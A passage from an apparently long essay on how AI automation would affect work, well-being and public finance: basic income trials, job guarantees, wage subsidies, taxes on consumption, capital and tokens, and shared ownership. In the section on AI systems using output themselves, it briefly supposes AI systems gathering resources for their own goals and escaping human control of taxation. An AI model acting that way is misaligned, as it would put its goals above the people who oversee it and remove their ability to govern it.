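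Judging by research on lottery winners, the dividend should have reduced the share of Alaskans in work by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think local spending offset this effect, because people spend their dividends in shops and restaurants, which then hire more workers. Their estimates vary with the method, and they did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, Alaska is a poor guide to an economy with AGI, because a restaurant with more customers could add machines instead of waiters.

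### What the trials cannot show

All these programmes ran in economies where employers still needed people. They can show how many people choose to work less when they receive money, but not how people would live if nobody offered them a job.

Most of the payments were also small or temporary. The Alaskan dividend is too little to live on, and few people would give up a career for $1,000 a month that ends after three years. A permanent $15,000 a year might lead more people to stop working, or to work less in the years before they retire.

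The trials also left out the people who would pay. Charities, private donors and oil revenue funded the programmes in Kenya, the United States and Alaska, so the studies included nobody like the person in the first table who earns $100,000 and ends up $18,000 poorer. Finland's government left taxes unchanged. VATT Institute for Economic Research's *The Finnish basic income experiment* notes that the trial therefore gave people a stronger incentive to work than any realistic national scheme could. It still had little effect on employment.

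Payments to a few thousand scattered people also can't show how a national scheme would affect prices. In Kenya, where whole villages received the money, Banerjee and colleagues found no clear rise in the price of goods, but households reported that their land had gained more value than they had received in payments. Some of this gain came from improvements such as new buildings. If the rest came from greater demand for land, a national UBI could also raise rents, and tenants would lose part of their payments to landlords.

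### Does it matter if people work less?

If labour is no longer scarce, output falls little when some people stop working. In the earlier example based on Restrepo's model, workers eventually contribute only 100 of an output of 10,000, so output would fall by 0.5 percent if half of them stopped working. In an economy without any compute, the same loss of workers would cut output by half.

The same can be true before full automation if jobs are scarce, because employers can replace people who leave with unemployed people. In a scenario where AI permanently displaces 6 percent of workers, Dynan and colleagues think policymakers might not mind people choosing to work less.

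But people working less could substantially reduce output if machines did almost everything and a few essential tasks still needed people. In Jones and Tonetti's example, where people do only the last 5 percent of tasks, output depends almost entirely on how much they work. Recipients in the OpenResearch study cut their hours and earnings by 5 to 6 percent. If everyone in Jones and Tonetti's economy did the same, output would fall by about as much. A large UBI could therefore do more harm shortly before full automation than after it, especially if it were funded by taxing the nurses and electricians whose work machines still couldn't do.

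### Keeping up with growth

Growiec and colleagues warn that a payment of a fixed sum of money would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. Linking it to prices would protect what it can buy on average, but recipients would keep falling further behind everyone else.

The US budget already has this problem. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI raised annual productivity growth in most of the private sector by half a percentage point for 30 years, federal debt would end up lower than forecast by 39 percent of GDP. Of those 39 points, 30 would come from spending that had not kept pace with the economy. Part of the apparent improvement would come from pensioners and people on benefits getting a smaller share of national income.

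Tying the payment to a price index could also fail to protect people from hardship. Suppose someone spends half of a $15,000 payment on rent and half on other goods, and rents double while other prices halve. The same purchases would cost $18,750. But if housing makes up only a quarter of the national index, the index would fall by 12.5 percent, and the payment would fall with it to $13,125.

Linking the payment to wages, as Social Security does for new pensions, would be worse if AI made wages collapse.

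The payment could instead rise with national output or with capital income. Suppose output per person is $90,000 and owners of capital receive 40 percent of it. Suppose output then grows tenfold and owners end up receiving all of it. That growth would take about 14 years at the 18 percent annual rate in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

| How the payment is set | Now | After tenfold growth and full automation |
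|---|---|---|
| Fixed in dollars | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Rises with output | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Rises with capital income | $15,000 | $375,000 |

Linking the payment to capital income makes it grow fastest as wages disappear. It also lets a government start small. A payment of $3,000 a year would cost about $1 trillion, or 8 percent of capital income, and would give people little reason to leave work that others still depend on. Under the same rule, the payment would reach $75,000 after full automation. If AI proved less capable than expected and capital's share of income stayed the same, the payment would grow with the economy.

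Capital income can also fall. Alaska bases its dividend on five years of returns so that one bad year in the markets reduces the payment less, but a household that lived entirely on such a dividend would also need a guaranteed minimum.

Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their own income. If output grew by 18 percent a year and the payment by 15 percent, recipients' share of output would fall by nearly a quarter after ten years and by more than half after thirty. Giving people shares in the capital would avoid this particular dispute, since their income would rise automatically with profits.

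## Whether money can replace what work provides

A basic income that kept pace with growth would still leave people without the other things they get from a job. Restrepo writes at the end of *We Won't be Missed* that work has let people feel that others depend on their efforts. If half of us stopped working today, he says, the economy would collapse, but with AGI "we would not be missed."

Restrepo has the whole workforce in mind, though, and few individual workers visibly affect national output even now. When a nurse resigns, her patients and colleagues miss her, but GDP hardly changes. People could still matter to others in this way in a very rich economy, as long as somebody still wanted a person to do the work.

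Pope Leo XIV argues on moral grounds that giving people money is not enough. He does so in an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, which he signed on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In passages that Dynan and colleagues quote, he accepts that poor people may need financial help in emergencies, but says it cannot be the only response because the goal is for everyone to "live with dignity through his or her own work".

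### What unemployment takes away besides income

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian factory town whose only large employer had closed. She later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a structure for their time, regular activity, contact with others, a shared purpose and a recognised place in society. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025), a study of the same town ninety years later, notes that Depression-era research generally found that unemployed people became apathetic rather than politically radical.

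Later surveys, recounted in *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011), show that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by more than the lost income can explain, and that people do not get used to it. Knabe and other colleagues found that long-term unemployed people feel about as good over the course of a day as people with jobs, because they spend the time on things they enjoy more than working. They are still much less satisfied with their lives as a whole.

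Surveys like these cannot show whether cash would make up for the loss of work, because people who lose their jobs may differ from those who keep them, and they lose their pay at the same time as everything else work provided.

### An experiment with work and cash

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work from those of money in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs. For eight weeks, some worked about three days a week, walking around their part of the camp four times a day and recording what their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. Others got the same money for answering a five-minute survey each week, and a comparison group got only a small fee for the survey.

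| Group | Weekly payment | Change in well-being index, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 450 taka (about $5.30) | +0.21 |
| Cash | 450 taka | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Comparison | 50 taka | |

The index combines measures such as depression, stress and self-worth. Workers were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the comparison group. When Hussam and colleagues offered the workers another week of work, about two-thirds were willing to do it without pay.

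Each cash payment was more than twice what the average participant had saved, so it was large enough to matter. The cash raised life satisfaction, but work did more for every other measure in the index. Workers came to feel more valuable to their families. Contact with neighbours and the survey's usefulness to the community seem to have mattered little, although the experiment was not designed to test these explanations.

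Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to very different places. More than three-quarters of the participants were depressed at the start, and they had few ways to fill their days. Someone with a good income in a rich country could travel, study or join a choir. In the Kenyan basic income trial, long-term payments made people less depressed, but those recipients still worked as much as people in the comparison villages.

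### Is it work that matters, or the expectation of work?

Most retired people seem content without jobs. Hetschko and colleagues followed 2,804 Germans who retired between 1984 and 2009 and rated their life satisfaction each year from 0 to 10. The long-term unemployed in the table had been out of work for at least two years.

| Status before retiring | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|
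| Employed | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Long-term unemployed | 6.12 | 6.47 |

Retiring changes little in the daily life of someone who has been unemployed for years, and average income in this group rose by only 6 percent. But nobody expects a retired person to have a job. Hetschko and colleagues conclude that unemployment hurts largely because people of working age feel they should be working.

Retirement closed only a third of the gap in satisfaction between the two groups. Much of the rest probably reflects the poorer health and lower incomes of the unemployed, because VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* reports that retirement returned their satisfaction to its level before they last became unemployed. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that the gain remained after they accounted for health, income and job search, and that it was larger when outside circumstances rather than personal choice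 led to retirement. However, part of the improvement may have come from a pension feeling safer than unemployment benefits.

Among people with no earlier spells of unemployment, retiring raised men's satisfaction by about 0.4 points and women's by almost nothing, other things being equal. In an earlier version of the refugee study, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2021) also reported that work benefited mainly men. Both results fit the idea that a social norm is responsible, since many societies expect men in particular to support a family.

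Employed people did not, on average, become less satisfied when they retired, as they should have if work itself were essential. Other research that Hetschko and colleagues cite suggests that the social norm of working matters. Clark found that the gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed people in Britain is narrower in regions with high unemployment. Stutzer and Lalive found a narrower gap where voters were less willing to cut unemployment benefits, which the two researchers took as a sign of a weaker work ethic.

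The norm probably explains much of the loss, at least in how people judge their lives, but it may not fade quickly. Only 11 percent of the refugees in the experiment had worked in the previous month, so having no job was normal, and most had lived this way for about two years. A few hours of work still helped them a great deal. Either they valued work for its own sake, or the norm had persisted through two years in which hardly anyone could follow it.

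The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Dynan and colleagues quote, thinks people will need to recover the outlook of the English gentleman, who did not work but whose way of life others considered dignified. The gentleman was also richer than people who worked, which probably contributed to his standing. Pensioners have a different claim to respect, because people see their pensions as earned. A 25-year-old who had never had a job and lived on the same payment as everyone else would have neither the gentleman's relative wealth nor the pensioner's claim to have earned the income.

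### What people say they want

Most Americans dislike the idea of a future without jobs. Dynan and colleagues report a survey in which Ramamurti asked 12,000 of them to imagine robots that could do almost any job better and more cheaply than people. Only 21 percent thought this would be mostly good, and 67 percent thought it mostly bad. But the question gave "people need jobs to have purpose and dignity" as the reason for calling it bad, which may have swayed some respondents.

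Ramamurti then asked how people should get an income in such a world. A guaranteed public job was narrowly the most popular answer.

| Poll | Situation described | Prefer jobs | Prefer cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | AI causes unemployment | 54% | 17% |
| Ramamurti | Machines do almost all paid work | 39% | 31% |

*AI could destroy the labor market* (Bruenig, 2026) reports the Blue Rose figures. That poll offered "good-paying jobs", which sounds better than a public works programme, so the two sets of answers are not strictly comparable. Still, people may become more willing to accept cash once they imagine that little work is left for anyone. Another 24 percent of Ramamurti's respondents were unsure. Karger and colleagues' survey found that economists support guaranteed jobs much less than the public does.

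### Guaranteed public jobs

The United States has hired unemployed people on a large scale before. Unemployment was above 14 percent every year from 1931 to 1940. The Civilian Conservation Corps gave work to about 3 million people. The Works Progress Administration also employed about 3 million, or about 6 percent of the labour force. The same proportion today would be about 10 million people, roughly as many as AI permanently displaces in Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario.

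Dynan and colleagues argue that public jobs on this scale must require little training or equipment, give workers a sense of purpose, and not replace much work that private employers already pay for. Construction no longer qualifies, because it depends much more on skilled workers and machinery than it did in the 1930s. Care for children and older people looks more promising, because many families will want more of it than they can afford and some kinds require few special skills. They expect machines to take over some of this work too, but think people will still want human carers.

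Austria has tried a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. After about eight weeks of training, participants could take a subsidised job at an ordinary firm or join a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. Staff fitted the jobs to each person's health and interests, and participants could propose their own projects. Accepting a job was voluntary, and everyone who was offered one took it.

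Kasy and Lehner randomly divided the first 62 participants into two groups, and one started four months before the other. In February 2021 they compared the people who had started work with those still waiting. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Outcome | Working | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Freedom from symptoms of depression | 0.69 | 0.64 |
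| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Only the differences in well-being and recognition are statistically significant, and only 43 people answered most of the questions. People already working also had about €390 a month more, so this experiment, unlike the one in Bangladesh, cannot separate the value of a job from the value of its pay.

Later surveys found that the gains largely lasted. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the programme took jobs from other residents. Its budget was €7.4 million for 112 eligible people, or about €66,000 each over three and a half years. The employment service would have spent much of this on them anyway. Its spending rose temporarily by 28 percent, and participants' incomes rose by as much as the extra cost.

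Finding suitable jobs for 10 million people would be much harder than finding them for 112. AGI would also make it harder to convince people that their work was necessary. The refugees believed that aid organisations would use their data, and the Austrians did things that their town wanted. Neither experiment tested how people feel about a job that a machine could easily do better.

People might mind doing pointless public jobs less than one would expect. Hussam and colleagues cite research by Soffia, Wood and Burchell, who found that 94 percent of workers in jobs that sociologists consider useless or alienating regard their own work as meaningful. But a public job would be more likely to give someone a purpose if another person wanted them to do it. Caring for a widower who enjoys the company, for example, would give someone a better reason to turn up in the morning than filling in forms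 that nobody reads.

### Wage subsidies

A government could instead pay private employers to keep hiring people. Dynan and colleagues note that abolishing payroll taxes would make workers roughly 15 percent cheaper to employ. Abolishing them might also make Social Security and Medicare look less like earned benefits, since those taxes help pay for them.

Suppose a worker costs an employer $20 an hour and a machine can do the same job for $17. Cutting the worker's cost by 15 percent is just enough to save the job. If the machine's cost falls to $10, the government has to pay half the worker's cost, and if it falls to $1, $19 of the $20. By then the subsidy costs almost as much as giving the worker the money directly, and the worker may realise that the employer mainly wants the subsidy.

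Austria's programme paid all of a participant's labour costs for three months and two-thirds for the next nine, and 22 people found ordinary jobs this way. A temporary subsidy makes sense when an employer might discover that a worker is worth keeping, but with AGI the subsidy would have to be permanent. It would do most for people's sense of being needed in work such as music lessons or home care, where customers may want a person but be unable to afford one.

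### Shorter weeks and earlier retirement

If there is less work for people to do, they can share it. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week and machines take over a quarter of the hours. Their employer can lay off 25 people or keep all 100 for 30 hours each. If everyone works shorter hours at the same hourly pay, their income falls by a quarter, and the government would have to make up the difference to leave nobody worse off.

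A short work week may preserve much of what a job provides. The refugees in Bangladesh worked less than eight hours a week on average, about half of what Keynes imagined for his grandchildren, and still benefited. But sharing work helps only if the people who lost their jobs can do the jobs that remain. An unemployed accountant, for example, can't cover the hours a surgeon gives up. And if employers are short of workers, shorter hours mostly reduce output.

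Earlier retirement has the same limits, but it gives older unemployed people a status that others respect. Dynan and colleagues point out that one purpose of Social Security in the 1930s was to persuade older workers to leave jobs that younger ones could take. They suggest Congress could lower the age for a full pension, which has risen from 65 to 67, and let people reduce their hours gradually before they retire. Retired people might also need help finding company and things to do.

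The German results suggest that earlier retirement could make long-term unemployed people in their sixties happier even if it created no jobs. It would cost money, because people would draw pensions for longer. Germany limited the cost by cutting pensions by 0.3 percent for each month of early retirement, so someone who retired five years early lost 18 percent of their pension.

A government could probably lower the retirement age by a few years without changing how people think about retirement. But if it lowered the age to 40, most people would retire partway through their careers, and other people might come to see them as unemployed rather than retired.

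## Taxing an economy in which labour earns little

Pensions, public jobs and basic incomes need funding, and today it comes mostly from people who earn wages. In the United States, individual income taxes provide 51 percent of federal revenue and payroll taxes another third, according to CBPP's *Where Does Federal Tax Revenue Come From?* Some of the income tax comes from dividends and other returns to capital, so labour's share of federal revenue is lower, at about three quarters according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*. Other rich countries also depend on wages. Across the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions each provide about a quarter of tax revenue, according to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*.

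If AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, governments will collect less from taxes on labour, their main source of revenue, just as more people need support.

### Why capital income bears less tax

The top US federal tax rate is 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, objects that the government taxes corporate profits twice. A company that earns $100 pays $21, and shareholders who receive the other $79 can owe another $19. The total, $40, is about what the best-paid workers owe on an extra $100 of pay.

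Michel is right about the top rates, but many owners pay much less. Shareholders owe nothing on a gain until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs never pay tax on it. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments have their own exemptions. Companies can also deduct the cost of equipment and the interest on their loans.

Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government would collect about 15 percent of the extra capital income from AI in tax. They estimate a tax rate of 10 percent on new investments that are barely worth making, and 28 percent on existing assets and exceptional profits. They assume the income is split evenly between these two categories, which gives an average of 19 percent, and then subtract 4 points for evasion. By comparison, the best-off fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes. The 15 percent figure is rough,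 and the gap between the two rates would nearly disappear if AI income consisted mostly of exceptional profits.

The table uses the earlier example, in which workers receive 60 of an output of 100, with wages taxed at 26 percent and capital income at 15 percent.

| Output | Wages | Capital income | Tax revenue | Transfer that restores wages to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, before AI | 60 | 40 | 21.6 | 0 |
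| 110 | 22 | 88 | 18.9 | 38 |
| 200 | 40 | 160 | 34.4 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 150 | 60 |

If output barely grows, revenue falls. If output doubles, revenue rises by 12.8, but workers need 20. If output grows tenfold, today's low tax on capital would raise more than enough.

### Is the tax base about to collapse?

The think tank ITIF concludes that governments should not redesign their taxes around a collapse in wages. It expects displaced workers to find other jobs. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), its paper on the subject, calculates how far labour's share of income would have to fall before the US government collected fewer dollars than it does now. The share would have to drop from 57 percent to 52 percent within one year, or to 21 percent within ten. It has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

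The ten-year figure is so low because ITIF assumes that the economy grows by more than 4 percent a year in dollar terms. After ten years the economy is about one and a half times as large, while revenue is the same as at the start. Revenue would therefore have fallen steeply as a share of GDP, from about 17 percent to 11 percent. But ITIF's model overstates the loss in one respect, because it leaves out any tax on the income that moves from workers to owners.

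ITIF is probably right about the next few years. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid growth from AI could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labour kept its present share of income.

With AGI, a wage tax could raise as many dollars as before and still not pay for an income that kept pace with the economy. In Restrepo's model, total wages stay constant under full automation while output keeps growing, so revenue from the tax would shrink as a share of output.

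*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) examines more extreme cases, including one in which AI replaces all workers. If a few companies controlled AI, most of the lost wages would become profit, and the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match what the government collects on wages. If competition made AI cheap, customers would gain through lower prices, but there would be little profit to tax.

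### Four forecasts of the federal debt

Dynan and colleagues compare four ways AI might affect the US economy over 30 years if Congress did not change its policies. Without any effect from AI, they expect federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent.

| Scenario | Extra output after 30 years | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in debt, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
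| 1. Everyone gains | 16% | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 39% |
| 2. Inequality rises | 16% | The best-off fifth | 49% |
| 3. Some workers lose their jobs, but new jobs appear | 16% | The best-off fifth | 49% |
| 4. AI permanently displaces 6 percent of workers | 35% | Owners of capital in the best-off fifth | 49% |

Debt falls further in the second scenario than in the first because people on high incomes pay higher tax rates. The fourth scenario has twice as much extra productivity growth, yet it reduces debt no more than the second does, because all the extra income goes to capital. If the best-off fifth received that income as a mix of pay and capital income, taxed at 25.9 percent, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP. It would end up at 81 percent of GDP, below its present level, instead of 126 percent.

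A rough calculation shows why the tax rate can matter so much. Suppose that in year 30 the economy produces 135 with AI, when it would have produced 100 without it. A 25.9 percent tax on the extra 35 raises 9.1, while a 15 percent tax raises 5.3. The difference is 3.8, or nearly 3 percent of that year's GDP. Because the shortfall starts near zero and grows steadily, it averages about 1.4 percent of GDP a year, which adds up over 30 years to 42 percent of GDP, close to the 45-point difference in debt.

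These forecasts leave out most of the cost of helping displaced workers. They also stop far short of full automation, since even in the fourth scenario most people still have jobs.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how governments should raise money as AI takes over more of the economy. In the first stage they describe, most income comes from machines, but people own the machines and spend that income. In the second, AI systems themselves use up a growing share of output.

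Wage taxes become inadequate in the first stage. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

s/(1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. With an ε of 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, but only 18 percent when the labour share is 20 percent. All levels of American government together now collect about 25 percent of GDP. Once the labour share fell below about 29 percent, no wage tax could raise that much.

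Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely mainly on taxing consumption, because it does not discourage investment. Suppose an investor has $100, which will grow to $200 if she waits. With a consumption tax that adds 25 percent to prices, she can buy $80 worth of goods now or $160 worth later, so waiting still doubles what she can buy. If the government instead took half of her investment income, her $100 would grow only to $150, and she would have less reason to invest.

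The same consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, because that wealth now buys a fifth less. As wages disappear, it becomes a tax on wealth alone. Replacing all current US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

Consumption taxes usually weigh most heavily on poor people, who spend a larger share of their income. But the government can return the revenue in equal payments. At a rate of 25 percent, someone who buys $20,000 worth of goods pays $5,000 in tax, and someone who buys $500,000 worth pays $125,000. If the two split the revenue equally, each gets $65,000, which leaves the first person $60,000 better off.

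Very high rates would lead some people to evade the tax and others to do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. If these responses kept the rate too low to support everyone, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on ordinary capital income. A small tax of this kind does little harm to investment.

Taxing consumption has support from people who agree on little else. Michel opposes special taxes on AI but would tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks a shift to consumption taxes would be less of a shock than Korinek and Lockwood suggest, because most rich countries already tax consumption through a value-added tax (VAT).

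The timing of revenue could be a more serious difficulty. If owners receive 90 percent of output and spend a tenth of that, a 37.5 percent tax on their spending raises 3.4 percent of output. The government will collect more when they or their heirs spend the rest. But people without wages need an income now, so the government would have to borrow in the meantime or tax something else.

### Taxing rents and sparing new investment

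Economists use "rent" to mean income beyond what it takes to make an activity worthwhile. Suppose investors will spend $100 million on a data centre only if it earns at least $8 million a year. If they expect exactly $8 million and the government will take half, they won't build it. The land underneath may bring in another $5 million a year. The government could take $4.5 million of that and the land would still be there.

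This is why Korinek and Lockwood would tax income from land, radio spectrum and monopolies heavily but spare the ordinary return on new data centres. They also suggest taxing orbital slots and rare earth deposits, although a tax on minerals could discourage companies from looking for new deposits.

A cash-flow tax can separate rents from ordinary returns. At a 50 percent rate, the government pays half the cost of a $100 million data centre and takes half of the $8 million it earns each year. The company invests $50 million and receives $4 million a year, so its return is still 8 percent. If the company has a monopoly and the data centre earns $30 million a year, the government gets $15 million.

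For this to work, the government must also share the losses of companies that fail. Suppose investors put $10 million into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail and one becomes worth $110 million, so the investors make 10 percent overall. A tax on the winner's $100 million profit, with no refund for the nine losses, could easily stop them from investing again.

Taxing land raises a different problem, because assessors have to separate the land's value from that of the buildings on it. Income from all natural resources, including land, is less than 5 percent of total income, so even a 100 percent tax on it would raise far less than governments now spend. But if the economy grew tenfold, 5 percent of it would be half of today's output, or about three times the cost of paying every American $15,000 a year.

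### When AI systems use the output themselves

A consumption tax stops working well if people do only a small part of the spending. This could happen if a few owners have everything they want and reinvest the rest, or if AI systems acquire resources for goals of their own. In this second stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital that AI systems control. They compare that capital to a growing tree, because harvesting more now leaves less to grow.

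In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent. The best rate is higher if extra income matters much less to people once they are rich, since they then have less reason to wait for growth. It is about 11 percent in one example where AI capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax. The table shows how much different rates would raise from an initial capital of 100 growing at that pace.

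| Yearly tax on AI capital | Revenue in year 1 | Year 15 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5 | 35 | 291 |
| 11% | 13 | 33 | 89 |
| 20% | 24 | 14 | 7 |

Weinzierl is less worried about taxing capital as long as people remain in charge of AI. Most countries already tax dividends and profits, and he thinks this helps the public accept the economic system, a benefit that standard theory leaves out. That could be worth some lost growth, especially in a very rich economy. But if people no longer controlled AI, he doubts that it would let them tax it. I find this objection persuasive, because a tax on independent AI systems is useful only while people can enforce it.

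### Which taxes keep their base

Growiec and colleagues assume that production needs both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and instructions from people or software. Once AI can provide all the instructions, the same program can be copied to every available machine, so only the hardware is scarce. The owners of physical capital then receive almost all income, and the shares going to labour and AI software fall towards zero.

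A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, would therefore lose its base in the long run. At first it might reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because a few people own most of the AI industry. The long-run result depends on the economic model treating software separately from hardware. But the price of a token also covers the chips that produce it, so a real token tax would probably keep more of its base than the model implies.

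| Tax on | Base under full automation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Almost disappears as a share of output | Raises least when people need most help |
| Consumption | Lasts while people do most of the spending | Owners can postpone it by reinvesting |
| Land | Lasts and may grow | Small today, and hard to value |
| Capital income | Approaches all of output | Discourages investment and may drive it abroad |
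| Wealth | Grows with capital | Hard to value, and light on the most profitable assets |
| Robots and compute | Grows with physical capital | Discourages investment in machines |
| Tokens | Shrinks if software becomes cheap | Makes AI more expensive for firms to use |

A wealth tax takes a smaller share of income from assets with higher returns, which is roughly the opposite of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend for rents. A 2 percent annual tax takes 40 percent of the income from an asset that earns 5 percent a year, but only 10 percent of the income from one that earns 20 percent. Its advantage is that owners cannot postpone it by holding on to their shares. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid only 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025. Saez and Zucman supported a proposal to tax those billionaires 5 percent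 of their wealth over five years. A federal version might be unconstitutional. The legal scholar Zachary Liscow would instead raise existing tax rates and end the exemption for gains that people pass on at death.

Taxes on robots and compute are capital taxes that apply only to certain machines. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave them until the second stage. They accept taxes on tokens or robot services earlier if only households pay, as with a VAT that businesses can reclaim. A family would pay the tax on an AI tutor, but a hospital would not pay it on AI that reads scans. If businesses paid too, the tax would build up as goods pass from one firm to the next, as the Cato Institute (2026) points out. ITIF adds that small firms, which are often slower to adopt AI, would find the tax hardest to bear.

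Some economists favour taxing robots specifically. Growiec and colleagues cite Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, and Thuemmel. Such a tax can make sense if high income taxes discourage people from working, because it supports the pay of workers who compete with robots, so that less has to be redistributed through income taxes. Lehr and Restrepo's case for a temporary tax on automation depends on workers needing time to change jobs. Neither reason applies once few jobs are left to protect.

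### How much tax would compensate workers

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) calculate the tax needed while people still help to build AI. In their model, AI can replace some workers, such as routine coders, and makes the engineers who build it more valuable. A third group, including doctors and teachers, needs no compensation because its pay rises with GDP.

The table shows a simple version with equal numbers of replaceable workers and AI builders, who all earn 100 at first. AI's productivity is 1 when firms begin to use it.

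| AI productivity | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of builders | Tax on builders that restores the others to 100 | Tax on builders that gives both groups equal incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 50% |

The tax rate needed to restore the old wage rises at first and then falls, because each worker can lose at most 100 while builders' pay keeps growing. The rate needed to share the gains equally keeps rising. A government could therefore cut taxes later if it had promised only to protect people's old incomes, but not if it had promised equal shares.

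Taxing only the profits of AI companies would not at first raise enough to compensate displaced workers. Jackson and Kanik consider a single company that controls AI and find that its profits are initially smaller than the losses of the workers it displaces. In a simulation with the same assumptions as the table, profits cover those losses only once AI is about six times as productive as when firms began to use it. Until then, the government also has to tax the builders.

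The model assumes that taxes don't change how much people work, so these rates may be too low. AGI would also leave no builders to tax. Jackson and Kanik suggest that the government could then tax whatever else AI needs, such as computing equipment, energy and land. That would work well for land, but companies would buy less equipment if it were heavily taxed.

### Slower investment

The Cato Institute argues that workers end up paying for capital taxes, because firms invest less, which slows wage growth. This is a strong objection to taxing capital while machines complement people, since a tax that leads firms to buy fewer trucks can lower drivers' pay.

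The argument against capital taxes is much weaker once machines can do everything. In Restrepo's model, extra compute no longer raises wages after full automation, so workers don't lose pay when owners build less compute. They lose only if slower growth reduces the payments they receive from the government. It therefore makes sense for governments to be careful with capital taxes now and rely on them more as machines replace people.

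### Capital flight and tax avoidance

If a country doubles its tax on AI profits from 20 to 40 percent and half of the profits move abroad, it collects the same revenue as before and may also lose investment. Taxes on land and consumption are safer for a country acting alone, because land cannot be moved abroad and a consumption tax applies wherever the goods come from.

A company can move its profits abroad without moving its machines. For example, a company with a data centre in Ohio can transfer its software to a subsidiary in a tax haven, then pay the subsidiary to use it. Price and Suresh recommend preventing this. Another option is to tax companies according to where they sell. If a company makes $10 billion in profit worldwide and 30 percent of its sales are in the United States, the US government could tax $3 billion of that profit, wherever the company keeps its software.

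Governments could also agree on a common tax. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* argues for a tax on corporate profits. Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan in which countries would instead jointly limit the number of robots and chips and sell permits to build them. Companies would have to pay for permits before they had any profits to hide, but governments would need to monitor factories closely.

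Countries without AI companies of their own could use sales taxes to raise revenue from the foreign AI services their residents buy. But if those residents had lost their wages, they would buy little, and the government would have little to tax.

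## Spreading ownership of AI and other capital

Under universal basic capital (UBC), a government would give everyone a stake in productive assets instead of taxing the owners of machines. Each stake would pay an income as the assets earn profits. Supporters expect this income to grow with the economy and to be harder for later governments to take away than a basic income.

### Why ownership would decide incomes

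Most people own little capital but can earn a wage, so incomes today are much less unequal than wealth. Growiec and colleagues use a formula for income inequality to show how automation changes this. In a simple version, where people who earn more don't tend to own more, it is

V = c²·V_K + (1 − c)²·V_W

where c is capital's share of all income, V_K measures inequality in capital income, V_W measures inequality in wages, and V measures inequality in total income. The table starts with a V_K of 4 and a V_W of 0.5.

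| | Inequality when capital receives 40% of income | Inequality when capital receives 100% |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.82 | 4 |
| Everyone earns the same wage (V_W = 0) | 0.64 | 4 |
| People own capital more equally (V_K = 1) | 0.34 | 1 |

Under full automation, even a perfectly equal set of wages would leave inequality unchanged, because wages would no longer matter.

Capital is also owned very unequally. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The next table uses their figures for who owned those shares in 2023 to show who would receive the income from them if a public fund took part of everyone's holdings and paid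 out its earnings equally.

| Households | No fund | Fund owns 5% | Fund owns 20% | Fund owns 50% |
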